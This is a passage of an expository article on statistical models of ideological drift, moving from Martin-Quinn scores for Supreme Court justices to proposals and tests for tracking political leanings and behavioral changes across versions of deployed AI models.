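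When the program reaches the last term, it draws a position for that term from the filtered distribution. It then works backward, adjusting each earlier estimate toward the position it just drew for the following term. If C is the variance of the filtered estimate, the adjustment closes a fraction C/(C + Δ) of the gap. For example, if C and Δ are both 0.1, the fraction is one half. If the program drew 0.5 for the next term, this term's estimate moves from 0.7 to 0.6, and its variance drops to 0.05. The program draws this term's position from the adjusted distribution and moves on to the term before.

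The backward pass smooths the final estimates, so a justice's votes in 1980 affect the estimate for 1975. Drawing the whole path at once also takes much less computing than updating positions one by one, because neighboring positions are highly correlated and single updates would explore the possible paths very slowly.

Martin and Quinn discarded the first 20,000 rounds and ran another 200,000, which took more than six days on a workstation of the time. A justice's estimated position for a term is the average of the justice's draws for that term, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimate is. The probability that a justice moved right between 1970 and 1980 is the share of rounds in which the justice's 1980 position is to the right of the 1970 one. The website Martin-Quinn scores (2025) still publishes updates and posted the data behind its scores for the 2024 term in December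 2025. According to the site, rerunning the original program will probably give slightly different results each time because they come from simulation.

### What the votes showed

The 3,450 cases came from the 47 terms between 1953 and 1999, when 29 justices served on the Court. Martin and Quinn left out unanimous decisions, which contain no information about how the justices differ. The remaining cases ranged from 40 in the 1996 term to 104 in the 1986 term. At most nine of the 29 justices voted on any case, so at least two thirds of the cells in a table of justices by cases would be empty. Overlapping careers connect justices who never served together. Earl Warren, for example, never served with Antonin Scalia, but William Brennan served with both.

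The clearest example of movement is Harry Blackmun, whom President Nixon appointed in 1970. When Martin and Quinn held every justice's position constant, their estimate for Blackmun was −0.04, near the middle of the scale, with a standard error of 0.04. No other justice had a smaller one. When they allowed positions to move, he began well to the right of center and retired well to the left. The constant model had averaged his early conservative and later liberal positions into a moderate one. Its standard error was small because he had cast many votes near the middle of the scale, and it did not show that his position had stayed there.

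The probability that Blackmun was farther right in 1980 than in his first term was 0.00. For Potter Stewart, the same comparison between 1979 and 1958 gave 0.14, which is only weak evidence that he moved left. Comparing only John Harlan's first and last terms would have missed his movement between them. He was almost certainly farther right in 1964 than in 1954, but the probability that he was farther right in 1970 than in 1954 was 0.55, so he had probably returned to about where he started.

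Letting the justices' positions move improved the model's predictions only slightly. The dynamic model classified 76% of the votes correctly, and the constant one classified 74%. For comparison, 63% of the decisions in the data were reversals. These accuracy figures come from the same votes used to estimate the positions, which favors the more flexible model, so the two-point gain is weak evidence of drift. The probabilities for individual justices are much stronger evidence. The dynamic model also located justices more precisely than a model that treated each term as independent, because it used evidence from neighboring terms.

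A single scale was adequate for most kinds of case. The estimates correlated well with the justices' overall records on civil rights, civil liberties and economic cases, but less well with their records on federalism (the division of power between the states and the national government) around 1970 and through the 1990s. Martin and Quinn suggest that a second dimension may have mattered in the federalism cases, or that the large turnover on the Court in 1970 and 1971 was responsible.

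### How many justices drifted, and whether it mattered

Later studies found that most long-serving justices changed position. Martin and Quinn (2007), in *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, found significant change in 14 of the 16 justices who had completed careers of at least ten terms. The 1998 study had found change in only nine of a similarly defined group of 16. Epstein and colleagues included justices who were still serving and extended the data to cover 1937 to 2005. Of the 26 justices with ten or more terms, 22 drifted: twelve to the left, seven to the right, and three in both directions at different times. The other four, Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Stewart and Thomas, stayed relatively stable.

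The findings about individual justices are less secure than these totals suggest. The 2002 paper found no trend for Warren, Tom Clark or Lewis Powell, but Epstein and colleagues list all three as moving left. It also found that Thomas was moving right, but he is one of their four stable justices. Epstein and colleagues had more years of data, but they also looked for change differently, by comparing each term with every other. A career of 20 terms has 190 pairs to compare, which gives many chances to find a difference. Warren is classed as drifting mainly because his first two terms were more conservative than the rest, and he hardly moved after that. "Drift" in this study can therefore mean anything from Blackmun's long shift to a brief settling-in period.

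To find out whether drift affected decisions, Epstein and colleagues compared the justices' paths with the cut points of particular cases. They put Blackmun at 1.86 in his first term, close to the 1.69 predicted from newspaper editorials written when he was nominated. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia*, and in 1976 he voted to uphold the new ones in *Gregg v. Georgia*. According to the estimates, he would probably have voted against the old laws if *Furman* had come up in 1976, and against the new ones if *Gregg* had come up after 1985. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Blackmun maintained that the Court had moved while his own views stayed the same.

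A large move may have little effect on votes if there are no cut points in its path. Scalia became more conservative over time, but he started so far to the right that his predicted vote rarely changed. Epstein and colleagues examined three cases from the early 2000s and found that his predicted vote would have differed in only one of them, and only during three terms of his career. Sandra Day O'Connor drifted left near the middle of the Court, where a single vote often decides the outcome. In 2003 she cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action program, which she would probably have voted against from her original position.

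### Straight lines and separate Congresses

Most research on the US Congress uses NOMINATE, a family of methods that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the early 1980s. NOMINATE assumes that members tend to vote for the nearer of two outcomes, and that an outcome's value to a member falls along a bell-shaped curve as its distance from the member's position grows. It usually uses two dimensions, the first of which is the familiar left-right one.

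The version for comparing members across time, DW-NOMINATE, has a much stricter rule about movement than Martin and Quinn's. A member's position on each dimension can change only along a straight line:

θ(t) = c + dt

where *t* counts the two-year Congresses in the member's career, *c* is the starting point and *d* is the change per Congress. A member can drift steadily in one direction, but can't go out and come back, as Harlan did, or change suddenly. In return, each path depends on only two numbers per dimension, so a single unusual Congress has little effect on it.

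Timothy Nokken and Poole devised a variant to study whether members who switched parties changed position suddenly. The Nokken-Poole method keeps the cutting lines that DW-NOMINATE estimated for each vote, which are the two-dimensional equivalent of cut points. It then estimates every member's position separately in each Congress. This is like letting Δ tend to infinity for the members while holding the items fixed, so the scale stays in place. Congress generates enough data for this because a member may cast hundreds of votes in two years, whereas the Supreme Court in Martin and Quinn's data averaged about 73 divided cases a term.

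A simplified calculation shows how the choice of method affects the estimate of a sudden change. Suppose someone's true position is 0 for five periods and 1 for the next five, and each period's votes measure it with an error variance of 0.2. The table gives the average estimates for the two periods on either side of the jump.

| Assumption about movement | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Period 7 |
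|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Straight line | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Random walk, smoothed, Δ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Separate estimate for each period | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The straight line shows the jump as a steady drift. The random walk follows the jump more closely but starts to rise before it happens, because smoothing uses later votes to estimate earlier positions. The separate estimates are correct on average, but each has a standard error of about 0.45, so the jump could be hard to distinguish from noise in any single career. Most updates to deployed AI models are jumps of this kind.

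### When the two ends vote together

All of these methods assume that, along a given direction, the probability of a particular vote either keeps rising or keeps falling, so the two ends of the scale can't both be likely to vote against the middle. But a left-wing member of Congress may oppose a Democratic bill because it does too little, while a conservative Republican opposes it because it does too much. A standard model can fit these votes only by making β small, which discards the information in them, or by moving the extreme members toward the center. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) reports that one such model ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats as centrists in the House elected in 2018.

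Their alternative, an unfolding model, gives each vote three locations instead of two, with "yes" in the middle and a "no" on either side. A member votes yes only if that option is more attractive than both of the others, so the probability of a yes can rise and then fall along the scale. If one "no" location is extremely far away, the model behaves like an ordinary one. In the House example, the unfolding model placed the same four Democrats among the most liberal members.

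Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces*, place positions on a circle instead of a line. Each position is an angle, so the far left and far right can be neighbors. When the justices occupy only a small part of the circle, the model gives nearly the same results as a straight scale.

Lei and Rodriguez applied dynamic versions of the circular and unfolding models to Supreme Court votes from 1937 to 2021. They compared each with Martin and Quinn's model on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The circular model did better in most terms. The main exceptions came under Chief Justice Warren Burger, from 1969 to 1986, and in the first few terms under Rehnquist. The unfolding model did better in all but about ten terms, most of them between 1966 and 1980.

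Models with a better fit often estimated similar paths for the justices. Under the circular model, most of the 48 justices moved much as they did under Martin and Quinn's. The models ranked the justices most differently around 1950 and in the late 1960s. For 1949 and 1950, Martin and Quinn's model places Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson in the center, while the unfolding model makes them the two most conservative members of the Court. The circular model divides the Court into three camps in those years, one of them made up of Frankfurter and Jackson. Lei and Rodriguez prefer their own results partly because historians regard Frankfurter as a leader of the Court's conservatives. This supports their results less strongly than the better fit does, because a justice's reputation can differ from his voting record.

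Blackmun's move to the left doesn't seem to depend on the shape of the scale, because the circular and straight models rank the justices similarly from the early 1970s, soon after he joined the Court. Hugo Black's move to the right does depend on the shape. On a straight scale, he started as a liberal and drifted toward the center over three decades. On a circular scale, he stayed in roughly the same place for most of that time, near the point where the two extremes meet, and then changed sharply between 1968 and 1969.

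## The case for placing model versions on a latent scale

Martin and Quinn's equations can be applied to AI models as well as to people. They require yes-or-no answers from several respondents to overlapping sets of questions, and AI models can supply those far more easily than judges can. Researchers have already placed language models on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters, and others have compared successive versions of one company's models. The missing step is to combine the two by letting a model's position on such a scale change from one release to the next.

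### Models on politicians' scales

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models the same bills, court cases and survey questions that American legislators, justices and voters had faced. They prompted each model to pretend to be a House member, a justice or a voter, so the results describe how it answers in that role. A few models are missing from each comparison.

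| Compared with | Shared items | Models | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 bills | 42 | Left of the typical Republican, spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases since 2006 | 40 | Left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, with a few beyond the most liberal justices |
| 60,000 voters surveyed in 2022 | 46 policy questions | 41 | All on the Democratic side, some well beyond the average strong Democrat |

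The Court comparison uses the static form of Martin and Quinn's model, which gives each respondent one position for the whole period. For Congress, the researchers used W-NOMINATE, a static relative of DW-NOMINATE. For voters, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that best captures how people differ. That sum accounted for 32% of the variation in voters' answers.

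The survey is the most promising of the three for tracking drift. On court cases, the models sided with the usual vote of the Republican appointees about as often as with that of the Democratic appointees. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. On the survey, where the political direction of a question is usually obvious, the models' answers were about as consistent as those of strong partisans. The choice of items also affects how the models rank. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and cases but among the most liberal on the survey.

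The result closest to drift comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who put the survey questions to three open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. They asked each version every question ten times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs, and used its most common answer. After fine-tuning, all three models moved left on both the 2022 survey and a similar one from 2024.

| Model | Points moved left, 2022 survey | Points moved left, 2024 survey |
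|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican are about 7 points apart on the 2022 scale, so Qwen moved nearly half that distance. Llama moved least, partly because its base version already leaned left on the 2022 questions. All three ended up near the average strong Democrat.

The base models do not seem to have answered at random, although random answers would also have put them near the center. Their most common answers agreed more than 85% of the time when the order of the options changed, while random answers would agree only about half the time. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuning can change the direction of a model's political bias. They used a different test, which puts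 human survey answers in the prompt as examples, because they consider ordinary questionnaires too unstable for comparing models.

Turning a base model into a chatbot is a much bigger change than most updates to a deployed chatbot, so ordinary updates probably cause smaller shifts. The three scales are also static. Aldahoul and colleagues call their estimates snapshots of specific versions at specific times, and they don't model how positions change over time.

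### Whether answers move together

A single position is useful only if answers to different questions tend to move together when a model changes. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One copy learned right-leaning answers, another left-leaning ones and a third balanced ones, all in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. The right-leaning copy moved right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning copy moved left. Some of the effect extended to everyday subjects such as vacation planning. A latent trait would produce this pattern, because a change in θ alters the answers to every question that depends on it.

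However, one number may not capture the whole change. Graham and colleagues also wrote prompts that probe hard-left views and had another model rate how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.11, and the copy with right-leaning training scored 0.31. A shift to the right doesn't obviously explain that increase. The training may also have made the model more willing to say extreme things in general, which would be a separate disposition with its own scale.

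### A scale that new versions cannot disturb

When analysts estimate people and models together, adding a new model can slightly change everyone's position. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoided this by building their scale from political parties alone. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's, along with each party's votes. Political scientists had already rated most of these parties on economic and cultural issues. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it unchanged to language models' votes.

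The models clustered in the economic center-left in all three countries. The study compares models at only one point in time, although the researchers note that their data would allow an analysis of drift. Because the formula doesn't depend on the models, versions tested years apart would get scores in the same units if they voted on the same motions. The method's weakness is that it estimates how votes relate to ideology from only 9 to 15 parties in each country.

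Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, built a similar scale from 184 members of the Swiss parliament who had answered 67 policy questions, and placed 66 models on it. He looked for a trend over time in 12 pairs of models and found that six had moved in each direction. This is evidence against a strong common trend, but it doesn't show that the models stayed still, because moves in opposite directions cancel out.

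### Comparisons between versions

Studies that follow models over time mostly use their own questions and scores. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) compared the March 2023 snapshots of those two models on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated names so that no version could change during the test. Across 4,000 answers, the newer versions leaned less to the left but still had progressive personality profiles.

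*Changing Tunes* (2026) followed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for 36 weeks, with 200 political questions every week. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and the models hedged more over time. A model that hedges more can look more moderate without having changed which side it prefers, which is a reason to measure hedging and political leaning separately.

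These findings are compatible with Barmettler's, since the studies covered different models and questions. But nobody can say whether the shift from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 was larger than the shift over those 36 weeks, because the two studies don't measure change in a common unit.

Even within one study, different questions can make versions hard to compare. Aldahoul and colleagues had a panel of AI models classify answers from real political conversations with ChatGPT. The share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 8.6 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but by only 2.1 points for GPT-4. Users had asked the two models different things, so the difference between the models may partly reflect the questions. A justice's percentage of liberal votes is misleading in the same way when the cases change.

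No published study appears to have fitted a dynamic ideal-point model to successive versions of one deployed AI model. Existing studies either place many AI models on a latent scale but treat each one's position as fixed, or follow AI models over time without estimating a latent trait.

### A dynamic model for versions

Such a model would need only small changes to Martin and Quinn's. Suppose a tester asks version *t* each question *j* a total of *n* times, in fresh conversations, and counts the answers *y* that show the disposition, such as taking a side. Then

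y(t, j) ~ Binomial(n, p(t, j))

p(t, j) = Φ(α(j) + β(j)θ(t))

θ(t) ~ N(θ(t−1), Δ)

The first line treats repeated answers to one question like repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The second is the equation for a justice's vote, with a version in place of the justice and a question in place of the case. The third is the random walk, with each release as a new period. For an alias that may change without notice, the tester can use the date of each test as the period. The analyst also has to choose the evolution variance, Δ.

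The main difference is that α and β belong to the question and do not vary with *t*. Martin and Quinn had to estimate new parameters for every Supreme Court case because each case comes up once, but a tester can put the same question to every version. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, treat fixed items as a special case of their own dynamic model, which they applied to public opinion and to Congress. Their model also handles graded answers, such as a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a tester would not have to reduce every response to a yes or no.

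Fixed questions also let the tester detect a shift shared by all the respondents, which the Court scores cannot do. If every company's models become less willing to take sides over a year, the response rates fall, and the tester can attribute the fall to the versions because the questions have stayed the same. The tester can also include a few open-weight models that never change as anchors, run on the same software each time. Setting one anchor at 0 and another at 1 fixes the scale's zero point, units and direction. If an anchor's answers change, something is wrong with the test.

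A related method comes from educational testing. *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) estimates children's progress from short quizzes whose difficulty is known in advance, and separates each child's progress from that of the whole cohort. It recovered individual paths with a mean squared error of 0.216, compared with 0.260 and 0.270 for two random-walk models. For AI models, the cohort could be the whole industry, and the individual could be one company's product.

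### How percentages can hide a shift

Suppose an update moves θ from 0 to 0.5 and every question has β = 1. The change in the response rate then depends only on α, which determines how readily models in general give the response.

| α | Response rate at θ = 0 | Response rate at θ = 0.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
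| 1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

The update is the same in every row. A tester whose questions all had α = 2 would see a change of less than 2 points and might conclude that the model had not changed, while a tester with questions at α = 0 would see a change of 19 points. On the latent scale, both should estimate a shift of 0.5.

The scale adds no evidence beyond what is in the answers, though. At θ = 0, one answer to a question with α = 2 carries only about a fifth as much information about θ as an answer to a question with α = 0. The first tester would get the right estimate on average, but with a large margin of error. Testers can reduce that margin by choosing, in advance, questions that the current version answers each way fairly often, whereas political scientists have to accept the cases that reach the Court.

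Replacing questions can hide a shift completely. Suppose the first test consists of questions with α = 0, and version 1 takes a side on 50% of them. Before testing version 2, the tester replaces half of the questions with ones on which models are less likely to take a side (α = −1). If version 2 has moved to θ = 0.5, it takes a side on 69% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones, so the overall rate is still 50%.

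In this example, the tester could find the shift without a latent scale by comparing results on only the old questions. But after several rounds of replacement, the first and latest tests may have no questions in common. An item response model can still connect them through the tests in between, much as Brennan's long career connects Warren with Scalia.

A tester can also use the table to check the latent-scale model. If a version's response rates rise by 19 points where α is 0, by 15 where it is −1 and by 9 where it is 1, all three changes imply the same shift in θ. If the rates rise on some questions and fall on others by more than chance would explain, as they might in case B of the earlier example, the tester should report the questions separately.

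### What is easier than with judges

A tester can fill every cell in a table of versions and questions, unlike a table of justices and cases, which is mostly empty. Every available version can answer every question, and can do so many times. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeating questions is difficult with people, who may remember a question they have seen before. A fixed model can answer each time in a new session, with no memory of the last one.

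Asking each question several times can make the estimate of θ much more precise. If a version with θ near 0 answers 100 questions with α near 0 once each, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.13. With ten answers to each question, it falls to about 0.04. But repetition helps only if the answers can vary as they would for users. Aldahoul and colleagues set the temperature to zero to keep answers stable, and at that setting ten answers give little more information than one.

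These standard errors also assume that every question follows its curve exactly. But an update may affect one question for reasons unrelated to the general disposition, perhaps because the new training data includes discussions of rent control. The statistical model should therefore include an extra random term for each combination of version and question. If that term has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error with 100 questions can't fall below about 0.05, no matter how often the tester repeats them. Beyond a certain point, adding questions therefore reduces the error more than repeating old ones.

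Researchers can also test old models on new questions, which they cannot do with a past Supreme Court justice such as Earl Warren. Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model from years ago. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between successive generations, and nearly half of the changes were declines. Qwen's accuracy on a test of social bias rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%, a pattern DW-NOMINATE could not fit because it models change over time as a straight line.

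Fan and colleagues kept the number of correct answers on each test but not the answers to individual questions. Anyone who wanted to fit an item response model would have to run all 12 models again. That is possible with open weights, but not with a closed model that its provider has retired or replaced. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly says that researchers usually can't find out later what a chatbot would have told voters in a given week before an election. It recommends questioning the models regularly, for example every day or week. For a latent scale, testers would also need to save every answer.

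### Too few versions

The hardest part is estimating how each question behaves across the scale. A product may have only ten versions, and if they have similar positions, their answers provide little information about the rest of the scale. Takayama and Shimizu note that the precision of these estimates depends mainly on the number of different models. Asking the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add an independent respondent. Ten versions of one product may provide even less information than ten unrelated models, because each version probably shares training data and methods with the one before.

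A tester can get around this by estimating each question's parameters from a large and varied group of other models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this for capabilities, then holds the parameters fixed to score a new model. A company's versions could be scored the same way, one release at a time, and the random walk would connect the scores. This assumes that each question works for the new version as it did for the models used to estimate its parameters.

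Data for a first trial already exist. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected answers from models throughout the campaign, but most of its analysis combines answers from different dates, and it leaves a deeper study of change over time to future work. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms twice a day for 30 days, and published all 16,500 judgments. Because the same items were scored repeatedly on a graded scale, a dynamic model for graded answers could use the data almost unchanged. Vasilyev also identified three changes in the services during that month that shifted the scores, so anyone who fitted the model could check whether θ moved on the days of those changes.

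## The case for testing for change directly

To place versions on a latent scale, the analyst has to decide how far θ can move between releases and assume that one number can summarize the answers. Many people who depend on a deployed model simply want to know whether it is still the same model as before.

A two-sample test answers that question by comparing two sets of responses and calculating how often a difference that large would arise if nothing had changed. It needs only two versions, whereas an item response model needs many respondents, and the tester can set the false alarm rate in advance. A direct test can also detect changes that a single θ would hide, such as those in 2023, when GPT-3.5's answers to many opinion questions changed while its response rate stayed nearly constant.

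### Betting against "no change"

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for auditors who want to keep checking one behavior, such as toxicity. The auditor needs prompts, answers from both the old and the new version, and a scoring function that rates each answer from 0 to 1. The auditor also chooses the permitted false-alarm rate, α, which is unrelated to the α of the voting models.

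The procedure resembles a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that something has changed.

1. Both versions answer the next prompt, and the scoring function rates the old version's answer *b* and the new version's answer *b′*.
2. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Its training on the earlier prompts makes φ higher for scores typical of the old version and lower for scores typical of the new one.
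3. The auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor stops and concludes that the behavior has changed. Otherwise, the auditor retrains φ with the new scores and goes on to the next prompt.

With α at 5%, the auditor stops when the wealth reaches $20.

In the earlier example of 100 policy questions, suppose φ is −0.2 for an answer that takes a side and 0.2 for one that doesn't. The wealth is then multiplied by 1.4 when only the new version takes a side, multiplied by 0.6 when only the old version does, and unchanged when both respond alike. In case A, 15% of the questions multiply the wealth by 1.4 and none multiply it by 0.6. Passing $20 takes nine such increases, which would come from about 60 questions. In case B, 25% of the questions multiply the wealth by 1.4 and 10% multiply it by 0.6, so passing $20 would take about 90 questions.

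This test compares the overall distribution of scores, not the answers to individual questions. If equal numbers of questions had changed in each direction, each pair of opposite changes would multiply the wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the auditor would probably never detect the changes.

### Why the auditor can keep checking

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when it is run once on a sample of a planned size. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeating such a test on an endless stream of data will eventually produce a false alarm, even if the model is stable. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this on scores from an AI judge, a model that rates another model's answers. A standard test at the 5% level, rerun on a rolling window after every new observation, raised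 a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Betting avoids this because the bets are fair when nothing has changed. In that case *b* and *b′* come from the same distribution, so multiplying by 1.4 is as likely as multiplying by 0.6. The auditor chooses φ before seeing the new scores, so the choice can't change these odds. Expected wealth therefore stays at $1 for as long as the test runs. A gambler who quits on reaching $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, because a higher chance would raise their expected wealth above $1, which fair bets can't do. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often the auditor checks.

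Richter and colleagues also compared their betting test with a standard test that they repeated after every batch of 25 prompts. For three unchanged models, the repeated test gave false alarms in 2, 0 and 2 of 24 runs, and the betting test in 1, 0 and 0. These are too few runs to show much, so the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to trust the betting test.

### Changes too small to matter

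Almost any update alters a model's outputs a little, so an auditor may want to ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance, ε. They define the distance between two versions as the largest difference in the average value of φ, across all permitted choices of φ. For a yes-or-no disposition, this is roughly the difference between the two response rates, so an ε of 0.05 permits a change of about 5 percentage points. At every step, the auditor divides the multiplier by exp(ε). If the true distance is no more than ε, the expected multiplier after this division is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε). This is never above 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

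The division also makes the test less sensitive to changes well above the tolerance. In case B, even the best bet increases the wealth by only about 3% per question, while the division reduces it by about 5% when ε is 0.05. The wealth would shrink, so the auditor would probably miss a 15-point difference.

Richter and colleagues suggest choosing ε by measuring a variation that the auditor already accepts. For toxicity, they used the distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. These distances are estimates, and some were still growing when the team had used all its data.

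Their first experiments set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on unsafe answers, saved ten checkpoints of each, and compared each checkpoint's toxicity with the original model's. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the least altered checkpoints of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. When the test compared the original model with itself, run with a different random seed, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

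Fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to toxicity also made Llama 3 more toxic. The researchers trained five copies on different sets of tasks, and the most toxic copy's set included describing code and detecting stereotypes. That copy was more toxic than a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to refuse less. At a low tolerance, the test detected the change in all five. A developer who evaluated only the skills being trained would have missed the increase in toxicity, so other behaviors are worth auditing after every update.

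For translation, the researchers set the tolerance at the distance between Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama from Aya 23 8B, a better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger models from the same two families, it detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Worked examples had improved the larger Llama's score almost as much as switching to Aya would have, so the tolerance was wide enough to cover replacing one model with the other.

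The test is poorly suited to finding a backdoor, a behavior that only a rare trigger sets off, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. It also requires a reliable scoring function, which researchers don't yet have for behaviors such as deception.

The scoring function can change too. If an AI judge assigns the scores and an auditor compares new scores with stored ones, an update to the judge may look like a change in the model. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, at regular intervals. A second betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, which only a change in the judge can alter. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

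### One token an hour

Scoring hundreds of answers is affordable for one audit but expensive for hourly checks on many services. Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost with log probability tracking, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens instead of the model's behavior. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities along with an answer. Fine-tuning and quantization usually affect all of a model's weights, so they tend to shift these probabilities for any prompt.

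1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. The API returns the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. The tester repeats this, for example ten times on each of two dates, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.
3. For each token, the tester averages the log probabilities on each date and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all the tokens is the test statistic.
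4. The tester pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the statistic. After many random splits, the share that give at least as large a value as the real dates did is the p-value.

The last step is a permutation test. If the model has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real split should look like any random one.

To find the smallest detectable change, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The smallest change the method reliably detected was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. The table compares the method with two others on all the altered versions. Accuracy is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

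| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes far smaller changes to the weights.

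The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. The permutation test's error rate does not apply here, because the live monitoring used a different rule. It compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is strict, so false alarms are probably rare, but nobody has measured their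 rate. The rule could also miss a gradual rollout, since each day would differ only slightly from the one before.

### Prompts where two answers tie

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), that needs only the text of the answer. B3IT uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

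At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. For most prompts, one token is clearly ahead and stays ahead after a small change to the weights. When two tokens are tied, rounding and small fluctuations in the calculation decide between them, so the model's choice varies between runs. Even a tiny change to the weights will usually break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of a tied prompt grows without limit, while the sensitivity of any other prompt falls to zero.

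The tester finds these "border inputs" by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The researchers found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester then records 50 answers to each border input as a reference. In the simplest test, the tester later collects a few more answers and concludes that the model has changed if either set contains a token the other lacks.

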